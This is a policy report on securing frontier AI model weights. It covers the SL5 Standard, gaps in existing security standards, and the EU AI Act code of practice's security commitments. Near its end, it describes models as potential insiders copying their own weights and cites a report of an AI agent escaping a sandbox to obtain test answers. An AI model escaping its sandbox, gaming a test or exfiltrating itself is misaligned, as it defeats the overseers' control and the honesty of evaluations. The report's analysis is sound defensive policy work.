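Lisa Thiergart and Yoav Tzfati wrote version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard with Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a researcher credited only as Guy. They work with the SL5 Task Force, which was founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes it as a project inside a US nonprofit. According to Thiergart and colleagues, about 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre providers. The standard's acknowledgements list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but state that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents.

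The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target depends on having already done the slow preparation. A developer can't construct a shielded building or set up a serious vetting programme in half a year. Chips take even longer, because the manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises the design. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, where a late start would rule out SL5.

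The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. It could get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it might tolerate a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the systems that use the weights directly are kept in smaller isolated zones called "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another, so the company has to carry encrypted disks between them to move large amounts of data. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

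A count of the published controls confirms the reported total of 43 in 10 families:

| NIST family | Controls | One thing the SL5 Standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tamper protection for AI chips |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify the security features of AI chips |
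| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Quarantine for all data from outside |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entry chambers with interlocking doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five grades of staff vetting |
| Configuration management | 1 | A ban on unapproved software in enclaves |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips that verify one another before sharing data |
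| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat programme |

Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chain security, rather than giving new instructions. One of those ten, the supplier inventory, comes from SP 800-161 itself, not SP 800-53.

Some requirements had no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so Thiergart and colleagues took them from the US intelligence community's rules for secure facilities. Rooms that give access to protected information need continuous walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against radio signals, and they can have windows only where safety codes require them. In the SL5 version, the company's own security chief or site manager accredits the facility instead of an official body, and company vetting replaces security clearances. The standard leaves open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance and whether private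 vetting can be good enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering personnel and facilities as well as technology.

The control against exfiltration, SC-7(10), shows how the overlay changes NIST's wording. NIST requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. The accompanying discussion suggests techniques such as monitoring traffic for unusual volumes. The SL5 version requires hardware at the edge of the Weight Enclave to cap the rate at which data can leave, so that even an undetected intruder would need an impractically long time to remove the weights.

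For a file of *S* bytes and a cap of *r* bytes per second, the theft takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. For the theft of a one-terabyte file to take a year, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, all the users of the enclave together could receive about 8,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a small research team but not for a large company or the public, so the standard suggests stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or processing results inside it. A thief who compressed the file to half its size would need half the time, so the developer should calculate the cap from the smallest copy that would still be useful.

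Even this control isn't yet specific enough for an assessor to use. Thiergart and colleagues let the company decide how often to test and list the specific bandwidth limits among their open questions. A developer could set a cap high enough for someone to steal the weights in a weekend and still argue that it had followed the control. To make SC-7(10) binding, a regulator could require a cap that keeps the theft time above a stated minimum, such as one year, and let each developer calculate the rate from the size of its model.

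Developers can't yet fully meet some of the other requirements. The standard requires AI chips themselves to block the host computer from reading protected memory, but as of March 2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor for this. The standard also requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks on AI models, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. If a legislature made version 0.1 binding immediately, it would be requiring products that nobody sells. The task force is trying to narrow the gap, and MATS, a research training programme, reports that it is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

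### Why SL5 has the shorter list

RAND lists 262 controls for stopping criminals, while Thiergart and colleagues list only 43 for stopping the most capable states, because the two lists cover different things. RAND's is a framework for the whole of SL3. Thiergart and colleagues call theirs a "partial overlay" that covers only measures with long lead times, and they say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

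The starting point for the full version is Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. IL6 combines several sets of SP 800-53 controls, including the "High" baseline of FedRAMP and a catalogue for national security systems. An online working tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, shows how the full version might be organised. It has a baseline and optional overlays for users with additional concerns, such as "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms". Two more overlays are still labelled as placeholders.

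Version 0.1 includes nothing from SP 800-53's families for audit records or incident response. A law or contract that says "The developer shall implement the SL5 Standard, version 0.1" could therefore require a company to build a room without windows without requiring it to keep proper logs. Drafters would have to require IL6 or an equivalent baseline as well, or wait for the complete overlay.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable catalogue for SL4, the level meant to stop routine state espionage. A legislator concerned about foreign spies can currently use RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL4, but it lists measures without testable wording. The SL5 Standard is a poor substitute because it assumes an isolated network, which would prevent a developer from using the same servers for a public product.

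A drafter could still assemble a first version of an SL4 catalogue by starting with RAND's SL3 controls, because the levels are cumulative, and adding controls from the SL5 Standard where the 2024 benchmark for SL4 includes something similar, such as hardware limits on outgoing data and protection of weights in use. The drafter would then need to do the same mapping against feasible routes, this time for an OC4 attacker. Given how much RAND's experts disagreed about SL4, I expect long arguments over which controls to include.

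### What a catalogue for weights leaves out

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that steals two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

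The strongest controls for weights do little to protect insights. Under a cap of 32 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte file would take about a year to transfer, but a 200-kilobyte research memo would take about six seconds. An employee could also explain the main idea in conversation. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a developer can't lock them in one enclave.

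Insights have their own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same classes of attacker as the weight levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence threats, and other risks from a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Careless employees are also a major risk because they may reveal sensitive details in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

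The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. It becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and runs an insider-threat programme. Many of these measures also help protect weights at SL3. At ISL4 and ISL5, the company may need isolated facilities and government-standard vetting, and may have to restrict researchers' travel and communication.

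The insight levels add to weight security. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer that wants to protect its insights must first protect the underlying models to a suitable level. A drafter can therefore write the weight catalogue first and add one for insights later. The second would be harder to pass because researchers need to talk to one another to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity at the top levels to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights.

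## Checking whether existing cybersecurity standards cover model weights

A legislature that proposes security controls for model weights will probably hear that frontier developers have enough standards already. Auditors visit them every year, customers ask for certificates, and NIST's general catalogue has more than 1,000 controls. If an existing standard already obliges a company to protect its weights against a capable thief, a new one would mostly add cost. Whether any existing standard requires this depends on its wording.

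### Five questions for any standard

1. Does the standard name model weights as an asset? If it refers only to "information" or "assets", the company decides whether weights count and how much they matter.
2. Does it name an attacker? It has to describe whom the defence must stop or how capable they are. A threat called "model theft" could mean an amateur or an intelligence service.
3. Does it reach both training clusters and inference servers, the machines that run the finished model? Copies of the weights sit on both.
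4. Does it have grades? Without them, a law can't use the standard to demand stronger protection for a more dangerous model.
5. Does it require independent testing? Someone who inspects policies and settings learns less about theft than an outside team that tries to get in.

The test measures only coverage, so a standard could pass on all five counts and still require very little. It also considers only what the text requires of a company, though a determined security team could protect weights very well under almost any of these standards.

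### Applying the test

Customers most often ask a developer about ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a similar standard for managing AI. A company can get a certificate for either. SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

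Four other documents deal with AI security directly. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's advice for software developers to AI. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223; 2025) comes from ETSI, a European standards body best known for telecoms. The US Department of Defense wrote a tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) to help its staff choose controls for AI systems. NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) would adapt SP 800-53 to AI. That project is unfinished, so the answers for it below come from its web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), and from an outline (NIST, 2026).

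| Standard | Names weights? | Names an attacker? | Reaches training and inference? | Has grades? | Requires independent testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No. The company lists its own assets (Annex A 5.9). | No. The company identifies its own risks (6.1.2). | Only if the company includes them (4.3). | No. The company decides which risks to accept (6.1.2). | Independent review, but no attempted break-in (Annex A 5.35). |
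| ISO/IEC 42001 | No. The company documents its AI resources (Annex A 4.2). | No (6.1.2). | Only if the company includes them (4.3). | No. The company sets its own risk criteria (6.1.1). | Internal audit only (9.2). |
| SOC 2 | No. It covers "protected information assets" (CC6.1). | No (CC3.2). | Systems used to provide the service (DC 3). | No. The company sets its own objectives (CC3.1). | An accountant examines the controls. A break-in test is optional (CC4.1). |
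| COSAiS (planned) | Yes (project overview). | No. It refers to types of attack (outline, control entries). | Both (outline, assumptions). | No. It assumes one baseline (outline, assumptions). | Undecided. Penetration testing is a proposed addition (CA-8). |
| SP 800-218A | Yes (PS.1.1, PS.1.3). | No. It lists weight theft as a threat (PW.1.1). | Development only (section 1, scope). | No. It ranks tasks by priority (section 3). | No. The parties agree how each will attest (section 2). |
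| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes (5.2.1). | No. The developer evaluates threats (5.1.3). | Both, in general terms (5.2.2). | No. It is a single baseline (clause 1). | Testing, with outside testers recommended (5.2.5). |
| DoD guide | In a passage on disposal (3.1.7). | No. It lists types of attack (Appendix B). | Both, for the department's systems (1.2, 3.1.2, 3.1.4). | No. It sorts systems by the harm of a breach (section 2). | Assessment, with penetration testing as an option (section 4, Appendix B). |

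None of the seven standards specifies which attackers to defend against or sets grades of protection, the two things that define a RAND security level. Two developers could follow the same standard while one defends against amateurs and the other against a foreign intelligence service.

The AI-specific documents partly address weight theft. Booth and colleagues include it among the threats a developer should model. DoD lists intellectual property theft and "full model access", and mentions foreign intelligence collection when it discusses suppliers. But these entries don't describe how much skill, time or money the thief has, so an assessor can't use them to decide whether a defence is good enough.

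SP 800-218A names model weights most clearly. Its task PS.1.3, which NIST rates as high priority, is to protect all model weights from unauthorised access and modification. Booth and colleagues recommend that people have only indirect access to weights, and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. They also recommend extra safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people and air-gapped environments (systems with no outside network connection). A developer that did all this would meet much of SL3, but it could follow the document and do much less, because the document is "not a checklist" and invites organisations to adapt or omit its items.

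The ETSI standard also leaves developers room to decide how to protect weights. arc42's summary, *ETSI EN 304 223*, lists the confidentiality of model weights among the qualities the standard requires. But the UK code of practice behind the standard asks developers for "proportionate" protections where weights could be confidential, and the developer usually decides what is proportionate.

Gaps in a standard's scope are easier to miss. SP 800-218A excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it does little to stop a customer from reading weights from an inference server's memory. SOC 2 tends to have the opposite gap, because the accountant examines the system that a company uses to provide its service, and that system may not include the cluster that trains next year's model. The Defense Department's guide covers both training and deployment, but only for AI systems run by or for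 the department, which excludes a chatbot sold to the public.

The guide also shows that a long list of controls can leave gaps in protection against theft. Its priorities for AI development include least privilege, encryption of stored data and penetration testing, in which hired testers attack the system. They also include dual authorisation for changes, which stops one engineer from altering a model alone, but not AC-3(2), the dual authorisation that could stop one engineer from exporting it. SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration, is also absent. A system's ordinary baseline may supply both missing controls. Penetration testing is on the list for development but not the list for deployment. Stakeholders also choose which of the listed controls to apply.

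Some of the documents include rankings, but these don't grade a company's security. SP 800-218A marks tasks as high, medium or low priority to help a company decide what to do first. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Type 2 is better evidence, but it doesn't imply that the controls would stop a stronger attacker. DoD concedes that there is currently "no one-size-fits-all answer" to the question of which security criteria are sufficient for AI models.

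### NIST's overlays in late 2026

COSAiS is the most likely route for a general standard to cover weights. The project's scope explicitly includes model weights, and one of its five use cases is security controls for AI developers. But the work is well behind its original schedule. In 2025, NIST hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, it issued an annotated outline for discussion and postponed the first formal drafts to between April and June.

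NIST updated the project page on 20 October, but the page lists nothing newer than that outline. In the update, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Older documents use the old name.

| Planned report | Subject | What the project page lists |
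|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Annotated outline |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | No draft |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | No draft |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents | No draft |

No published overlay helps a developer protect its own frontier weights. NISTIR 8605C, the planned overlay for developers, might, and NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer overlay could map the controls in SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A and to a draft on managing the misuse of AI models. SP 800-218A doesn't discuss attackers, so a mapping to it alone wouldn't either. The misuse draft has an objective on model theft, so NIST could use the overlay to describe thieves more precisely.

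The outline for predictive AI gives some idea of how strict the series may be. NIST worked through 11 example controls for two uses, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. It added explanation to all 11 but didn't change any of the underlying requirements. It suggested wording to fill in a blank in only one control, vulnerability scanning, and that wording still includes "organization-defined intervals", so the company still chooses how often to scan.

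NISTIR 8605C's treatment of SC-7(10), the control for preventing exfiltration, would be a poor fit for a frontier developer. NIST assumes that exfiltration may matter less during development and training, and applies the control to deployment and maintenance. That may be sensible for a model that screens CVs, but an unreleased model on a frontier developer's training cluster may be the most valuable thing the company has.

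The series also assumes that a breach would do moderate harm and that the organisation has already implemented the matching baseline. NIST has said it will revisit this. The high-impact baseline would be a more natural starting point for frontier weights, and unlike the moderate one, it includes penetration testing by an independent team.

### European standards work

Europe has a finished standard for securing AI, though it was not written to satisfy the AI Act. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicts. *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that an earlier version had 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that a company could track. WiredGov traces the new standard to the UK code and to guidelines from the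 British and American cybersecurity agencies, and expects the UK to update its code to match. ETSI's separate TS 104 216 explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

ETSI lists the AI Act as background reading that is not required for conformance. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" for directives or regulations connected with the standard. ETSI has dealt with the Act separately. Workshop slides published by NASK, a Polish research institute, describe an ETSI project (TR 104 065) that compares ETSI's work with the standards the Act needs and looks for gaps.

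The standards meant to support the Act come mainly from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies. The committee's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in early 2026. It supports the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Those requirements largely aim to stop outsiders from changing how a system behaves. The Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a separate cybersecurity duty, so prEN 18282 may be the wrong standard for a company that wants guidance on protecting frontier weights. Neither prEN 18282 nor the ETSI standard automatically has the legal effect of a harmonised standard for the general-purpose model duty.

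### What a certificate proves about theft by a state

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an outside body has checked that a company, within a stated scope, assesses its security risks, assigns people to deal with them, keeps records and corrects problems. This kind of organised management is useful because many thefts start with an account that someone forgot to close.

A certificate under this standard proves very little about whether a foreign intelligence service could take the weights. For example, a developer's certificate might cover only "the operation of our chat service", which leaves out the research cluster. Even within that scope, the company's risk register might list state espionage as a risk that the responsible manager has accepted because stronger defences would cost too much. An auditor can pass all of this, since the standard lets a company set its scope and accept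 risks as long as it follows its own process. The certificate would still be accurate if spies then copied the weights from the research cluster.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, 10 of them are badly configured, and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance that the auditor sees none of the 10 is about 78 percent. The sample can still show that most accounts are in order, which is enough for an audit of a management system. But a state team with a year to work needs only one of the 10, and it will look specifically for accounts that differ from the rest.

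A SOC 2 report has similar limits. The accountant assesses whether the controls were adequate to meet the company's commitments to its customers. If those commitments concern customers' data and the availability of the service, a clean opinion may have no bearing on the security of model weights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less relevant still, because it concerns how a company governs its AI work in general, including how its systems affect people.

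Whatever a developer's certificate is worth, an assessor can still get a real basis for judging its security by asking for four other documents. The scope statement shows whether the certificate covers training clusters. The Statement of Applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 requires, lists the controls the company chose and its reasons for leaving others out. The risk register should have an entry for the theft of weights, with an assumed attacker and a decision about what to do. If the company has had a penetration test, the instructions to the testers show whether they were asked to try to steal the weights.

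### Extending what already exists

The developers' objection is much stronger when they ask to extend existing standards than when they ask to leave them unchanged. Stealing weights mostly involves ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and disloyal staff, which general standards already address. A company with a working ISO/IEC 27001 programme has an asset inventory, access reviews and a way to handle incidents, all of which it would need for SL3. RAND and the SL5 Task Force adapted an existing standard, SP 800-53.

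The assessors who would check compliance also exist already. *SAFE-AI*, MITRE's framework for securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), argues that they can keep largely the same process when the new threats and controls use existing frameworks. It supplies interview questions and answers for the controls that AI affects. A new standard would need its own training, software and accreditation before anyone could certify against it.

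Buyers already write these standards into contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Pentagon has often required compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards, and it expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance as a basis for new requirements. Contracts could also require developers to follow a NIST overlay for weights, without a new licensing scheme.

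An extension would have to supply the answers missing from the table. For a developer that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an invented clause might read: "The certified scope shall include every system that stores, trains or runs a frontier model. The risk assessment shall assume attackers of OC3 capability and shall not treat weight theft by such attackers as an acceptable risk. An independent team shall attempt to copy the weights at least once a year." This clause specifies the asset, the attacker, the systems and the test. A legislature could add grades by requiring developers of more dangerous models to assume attackers of OC4 capability. The clause would still need a supporting catalogue such as RAND's.

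A requirement like that belongs in an overlay or a separate annex. ISO/IEC 27001 has to suit hospitals, banks and small software firms, and its committee is unlikely to impose rules on all of them for the sake of a few AI developers. The committee has also revised the standard slowly, with editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022. NIST can move faster in principle, but it has already missed its first dates for COSAiS. An overlay may also change little unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, since NIST tells organisations they can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

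Familiar auditors are an advantage only if they can assess how well model weights are protected. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors whose criteria come from conventional IT may fail to address important AI-specific threats. This is probably less of a problem for weight theft than for, say, poisoned training data, because a stolen password works the same way in an AI company as anywhere else. It is harder to assess defenses against strong attackers. An auditor who can confirm that access reviews take place may not know how a state team of a hundred specialists would get around them.

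Extending existing standards is therefore most convincing up to about SL3. At SL4 and SL5, the defence depends on isolated facilities, protected chips and vetted staff, which commercial certificates barely cover. Most people with experience inspecting secure facilities work for governments or their contractors, not for the firms that issue ISO certificates.

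## Writing weight security into European Union rules

European Union law already requires frontier developers to protect their models against theft, but it doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. Their developers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Developers that follow it name the attackers they intend to stop, then install the listed safeguards or equivalents. Two earlier drafts had required RAND's SL3 instead.

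### The duty, the code and harmonised standards

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write the code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act and give OpenAI's o3, now an old model, as an example of the models its safety and security chapter covers. *European Union unveils AI rules to boost safety, transparency and trust* (Satariano, 2025) reports that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way, which could take longer and cost more.

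Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to comply with the Act, but only limited protection. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a developer has met its obligations under the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, could therefore find a company's security inadequate even if it agreed that the company had kept every commitment in the code.

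A harmonised standard would protect the developer better. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Act presumes that a developer who follows one complies with the duties the standard covers. The AI Office would have to overcome that presumption to challenge the developer. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) described the code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists. Neither of the European standards described in the previous section automatically counts as a harmonised standard.

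The content of a future standard will matter as much as its legal force. If the standard required SL3, a developer at SL3 would no longer have to argue that its security was adequate. If it copied the code's present wording, each developer would be presumed to comply at whatever level it had chosen for itself.

### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the code deals with theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Under Measure 6.1, the developer writes a Security Goal stating which threat actors its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

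This target names types of attackers but doesn't specify how capable they are. "Non-state external threats" could mean RAND's OC1 amateur with $1,000 or its OC3 team with $1 million. An insider could be a temporary contractor or the engineer who runs the storage system. The target covers states only if the developer expects them to attack, so a company can leave out foreign intelligence services by claiming it doesn't expect them to.

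Measure 6.2 then requires security that meets the goal, including the safeguards in the code's Appendix 4. The word "including" makes the appendix a minimum, so a developer that installs every listed safeguard must still do more if those safeguards don't meet the goal. The developer may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective.

The developer may also introduce safeguards in stages as its model becomes more capable. This makes sense during training, when an early version may be worth little to a thief. But the code sets no timetable, and RAND allows six to 12 months to reach SL3. A developer that started only after a test revealed a dangerous capability could spend most of a year with weaker security than its model needed. The duty to consider expected capabilities gives the AI Office a reason to object to such a delay.

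Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so even a retired model on a backup disk needs protection unless it is exempt. The code's only exemption is for models that are less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model like that. One company's open release can therefore end its competitors' duty to protect their older models.

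The code doesn't explain how to compare two models' capabilities. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at coding and general knowledge but better at virology. Its developer might claim the exemption based on an average score. However, the code also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a closed model should be exempt only if it is weaker in every capability that could contribute to such a risk, so this one should not be exempt because it is better at virology.

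### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives in five groups, each with at least one listed safeguard.

| Group | Objectives | Examples of listed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for removable media and regular software updates |
| Protecting unreleased parameters | 6 | A register of every device and location that holds them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and 256-bit encryption |
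| Hardening interfaces to the parameters | 4 | A check at least every six months on which people and software have access, and limits on the rate of output |
| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, and isolated environments around models |
| Security assurance | 7 | Outside security reviews, staged attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, and monitoring of all networks and devices |

"Unreleased" here means that the developer hasn't published the parameters, even if customers can use the model through a chatbot. The list includes all three safeguards from the earlier invented checklist (encryption, multi-factor login and a register of copies), and an assessor could check most of the others fairly easily.

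The appendix also deals with the flaw that lets a paying customer read weights from a server's memory. It lists confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program uses it. Confidential computing goes beyond SL3, but the developer has to use it only "as appropriate". The same words qualify encryption, outside reviews, staged attacks and rewards for reporting flaws. A developer that skips one of these five safeguards can argue that it wasn't appropriate, and the AI Office then has to dispute that judgement.

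Stating an objective for each safeguard makes it easier to judge whether a substitute meets it. Under the code, for example, developers should keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A developer that used a central key management system instead would have to explain how that system prevents unauthorised access to stored weights.

Some objectives are too weak to support this test. The objective for social engineering is "reduction of the risk", and the only listed safeguard is email filtering. Almost any measure would meet that objective by reducing the risk a little. A developer whose Security Goal includes protection against crime syndicates, which are good at tricking employees, would need more than a filter, but the appendix doesn't specify what.

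The code also treats a developer's own models as insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights to an outside server. The listed safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model runs, but sandboxes can fail. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from one in July 2026 through an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages. The agent was trying to get the answers to a test and took no weights, but a model trying to copy itself could use the same kind of flaw.

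### What the developer has to report

Before launching a model, the developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the safeguards in place and how they meet the goal. The developer must also justify any substitutes for the listed safeguards. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from outside security reviews, within the limits of confidentiality.

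Measure 7.3 requires a developer to tell the regulator how far its safeguards align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance", and the code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* only as an example of such a document. A developer could compare itself with ISO/IEC 27001 instead, or report that it meets RAND's SL2, and comply either way, because the measure requires disclosure and doesn't make RAND's scale mandatory.

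The comparison is still useful to the AI Office. It is hard to check a claim that security is "robust", but if a developer claims to meet SL3, the AI Office can ask about each measure in the SL3 benchmark. It could also ask every signatory for the same comparison to see which developers have unusually weak security.

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which outlines the security it will need at each tier of risk. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days of completing it. If the company uses all the time allowed, the AI Office has about a week to read the framework before the launch. By then, the weights may have been on the company's servers for months.

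### How SL3 left the text

The drafts confirm that SL3 was once the required level. The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure, and respondents asked for something more concrete. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) then set a specific level, and its drafters said they expected feedback on it. The Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), dates the second draft to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025.

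| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required strength | In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark | At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent | A goal the developer sets |
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects them | SL4 or equivalent required if the developer reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | In the goal only if the developer expects them |
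| Listed safeguards | A minimum list | Illustrative examples | Required, unless the developer uses equivalents |
| What to protect | Weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights | Weights and associated assets, including training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as necessary | Regular, as appropriate, if the company's own expertise is inadequate |

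The second draft uses SL3 to refer to RAND's list of measures, while the third uses it to refer to the result those measures should achieve and turns the listed safeguards into examples. The third draft explains the change as a response to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive.

The third draft specified the attacker that developers had to defend against but left the choice of safeguards open, whereas the final code specifies most of the safeguards and leaves open how strong an attacker they must stop. The final code is therefore better for a developer that doubted it could reach SL3, but worse for one that dislikes being told which tools to use.

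The third draft's rule on state attackers would have been especially demanding. RAND estimates that leading states can run OC4 operations so often that a frontier developer could hardly claim not to foresee one. Although the rule was conditional, in practice it would have made SL4 the minimum for the leading companies, and RAND's own experts disagreed about which measures would work at that level. This may explain why the drafters gave up fixed levels, but that is a guess, since the final code has no note on the change next to Commitment 6.

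The public reaction was to the code as a whole, not to SL3 specifically. Satariano reports that some critics accused regulators of weakening the rules to win industry support, and that technology companies had played a major part in the drafting. Meta, by contrast, objected that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The critics' charge fits the change in required strength, since the final code would allow a goal that both earlier drafts would have ruled out. It fits the safeguards less well, because the final code requires items that the third draft had offered as examples.

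The removal of "associated assets" received less attention but may also matter. Both drafts would have protected unpublished research know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider valuable enough to need its own security levels. Commitment 6 no longer mentions this know-how, although some of the commitment's safeguards, such as background checks, would incidentally protect it.

A signatory can still choose SL3 for itself. *Safety Security Framework*, an example for developers to copy, calls for security of at least SL3.

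### Two signatories with different goals

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have signed the code and are about to launch closed models of similar ability, which no downloadable model matches. Each company has found that its model, without safeguards, would greatly help someone plan a large cyberattack. Alder's Security Goal covers insiders, criminal groups of OC3 capability and state teams of OC4 capability. Birch's covers "opportunistic outside hackers and individual employees acting without permission". Both companies have the same actual security, about SL3.

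The AI Office can't object merely because Birch has a lower security goal than Alder, since the code doesn't require signatories to have the same goal or to reach any RAND level. Alder's choice is some evidence of what a careful company expects, but the AI Office has to keep Alder's report confidential, so it can't simply show it to Birch.

It can object that Birch has narrowed the categories. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to include non-state external threats, and organised criminal groups are the most obvious example. Birch might answer that opportunistic hackers are non-state attackers too, and that the measure doesn't specify how capable such attackers must be. This fits the literal wording but is hard to reconcile with the code's aim of reducing systemic risk.

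The AI Office can also ask which attackers Birch expects. If Birch's security team keeps a file on attempted intrusions by foreign governments, the company plainly expects such attackers and has to include them. If it has no such file, the AI Office can point to RAND's estimate of how often states mount these operations. Birch could reply that states run many operations but have shown no interest in Birch, but this would be a weak answer because Birch advertises its model as one of the best in the world, which would make it an attractive target.

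The AI Office's best argument comes from Birch's own risk assessment. Commitment 4 allows a developer to proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable, with a safety margin in case safeguards fail. Birch considers its model acceptable because filters block dangerous requests and staff monitor how customers use it. A stolen copy would have neither protection. Measure 7.3 requires Birch to assess the model's risk both with safeguards in place and when testers have drawn out its full abilities, and to compare the two. If the second risk is unacceptable, Birch must show that people who would misuse the model are unlikely to steal it. It can't show this because its security goal doesn't cover criminal groups.

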